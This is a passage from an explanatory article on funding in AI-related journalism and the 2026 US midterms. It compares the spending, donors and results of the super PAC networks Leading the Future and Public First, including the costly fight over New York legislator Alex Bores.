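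OpenAI's own spending on journalism is substantial. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft funded a $10 million programme, half in cash and half in credits for their software, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). Five news organisations, including The Seattle Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer, were each to get $500,000 to hire an AI fellow for two years. In July 2026 OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, another $5 million and $3 million in credits, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). In September OpenAI (2026) said it would also work with journalism schools at the City University of New York and Northwestern.

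These fellows mainly help newsrooms use AI, whereas Tarbell's report on it, so OpenAI can't easily use them to place a story. But a struggling newspaper that depends on OpenAI for a salary and software has a reason to soften its coverage of the company, and that reason applies to the whole newsroom rather than to one reporter.

Foundations closer to AI ethics fund journalism too. Ford and MacArthur, which helped Gebru start her institute, have supported The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom known for investigating biased algorithms. A reader who distrusts donor-funded coverage of AI would have to discount some of the best reporting on present harms as well as reporting on future ones.

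### The 2026 elections

By the 2026 midterms, people who had complained about billionaires' money in AI policy were also spending a lot of billionaires' money to influence it. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025, after the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. It wanted a single national framework that would override those laws. Fortune (2025) reported that its backers hoped to copy Fairshake, a super PAC that had spent heavily in 2024 to defeat politicians sceptical of cryptocurrency.

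Public First started a few months later to oppose it and support stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead its super PACs, each of which focuses on one party.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, $25 million; his business partner Ben Horowitz, $25 million; Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, at least $20 million to the network's nonprofit |
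| Raised | $80.8 million by its super PACs | Over $80 million by the end of June, by its own account |
| Spent on congressional races | $37.3 million by late November | $20.8 million by July |
| To support Democrats | $10.3 million | $15.6 million |
| To support Republicans | $18.8 million | $4.7 million |
| To oppose candidates | $8.2 million, all against one Democrat | $98,000 |

Most of these figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Networks*, two pages of a tracker that the writer Molly White built from official filings. Paying readers fund White's newsletter. The total that Public First claims to have raised comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

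The table covers Public First's spending only up to the summer, but the tracker gives a rough upper limit for the whole campaign. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs of every kind spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future spent $37.3 million of that, which leaves about $42 million for Public First and all the smaller groups. So the two networks may have spent similar amounts, and the safety side was certainly well funded.

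Public First was less open about its donors than Leading the Future. Leading the Future (2026) told the Federal Election Commission that its main committee had $51.1 million in the bank at the end of March, and White's tracker names the people who gave most of it. The main committee of Public First (2026) reported less than $500,000 at the end of June. Much of that network's money goes through Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors. One of the network's super PACs, which backs Republicans, had raised $5.4 million by June, 90% of it from the nonprofit, according to the Campaign Finance Dashboard. The same records show $100,000 from Jan Leike, who once helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team and now works at Anthropic.

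Leading the Future also has a nonprofit with undisclosed donors, Leamer's Build American AI, so neither side's funding is fully public. But Public First Action's election filings don't show whether Moskovitz or Tallinn donated, which is awkward for a network whose cause has spent years answering questions about hidden money.

Anthropic gave its money on the condition that the nonprofit not use it for elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis in The Intercept, a nonprofit outlet started with money from eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The condition has a limited effect, because a group that plans to spend $20 million on ads about AI policy and $20 million on candidates could have Anthropic pay for the ads and spend all its other donations on the candidates. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network, with no such condition.

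Anthropic said it made its gift because it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while its opponents spent vast sums, according to an NPR story (WYSU, 2026). White told NPR that the contest mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, hardly distinguishes between the two companies and counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors as a single "influence operation".

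That is a slight exaggeration, because the two networks wanted different laws and spent millions against each other. But the center is right that the largest known donors on both sides had a financial stake in AI. The claim about motive is therefore easier to support for the 2026 election money than for the 2015 research grants, whose donors couldn't yet own shares in Anthropic.

### Alex Bores and the general election

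The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him. Public First and other safety groups spent $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). The two networks spent 42% of their $50.7 million total for the year's primaries on his race, according to Sledge's figures.

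Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote and had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. The industry had kept out a candidate who helped write a law it disliked, but the winner sounded much like him on AI safety. The safety groups' $19 million failed to win Bores the seat, just as Bankman-Fried's spending had failed to win one in Oregon four years earlier.

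Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" and "a strategic victory" in a press report reposted by Encode. He claimed that pressure from his network had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future in the preceding weeks. OpenAI did change its position, but Carson had an interest in taking credit. The White House had also become more interested in regulating advanced models by then, which gave OpenAI another reason for the change.

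Both networks did well in the other primaries. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters, according to a news report on Democratic congressman Ted Lieu's website. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's. Its winners included Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat on the House Science Committee. One of its super PACs had spent nearly $3 million on her, according to the Campaign Finance Dashboard.

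These win rates mean little, because a super PAC can improve its record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway, which also earns it some gratitude. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) makes this point, describing the two industries' super PACs as undefeated in races that were never in doubt.

The advertisements often had little to do with AI. One told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", and another in Texas praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, published by the investigative outlet Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 video campaigns, including these two. Voters who saw the ads could easily have missed that AI policy was the reason for the spending.

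In the general election, Leading the Future mostly avoided close races. Its largest bet was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, for whom it spent $5.2 million over the whole campaign. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Results from other close races, as listed in White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, were mixed for Public First and poor for its rival:

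| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First spent $263,000 on the Republican Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First spent $960,000 on the Republican Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future spent $509,000 on the Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary; a smaller pro-regulation group spent $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |

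Three of the four races went the same way as the national vote. Democrats took control of Congress, and Stan reports that in the closest races most Republicans with money from either network lost. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the safety groups with Evans's defeat or blame them for Marques's. Anger at data centres probably mattered more than either network's spending. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, published in Time, that this anger helped shape key races. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

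Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. Altman, whose company's president was one of the group's largest donors, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.
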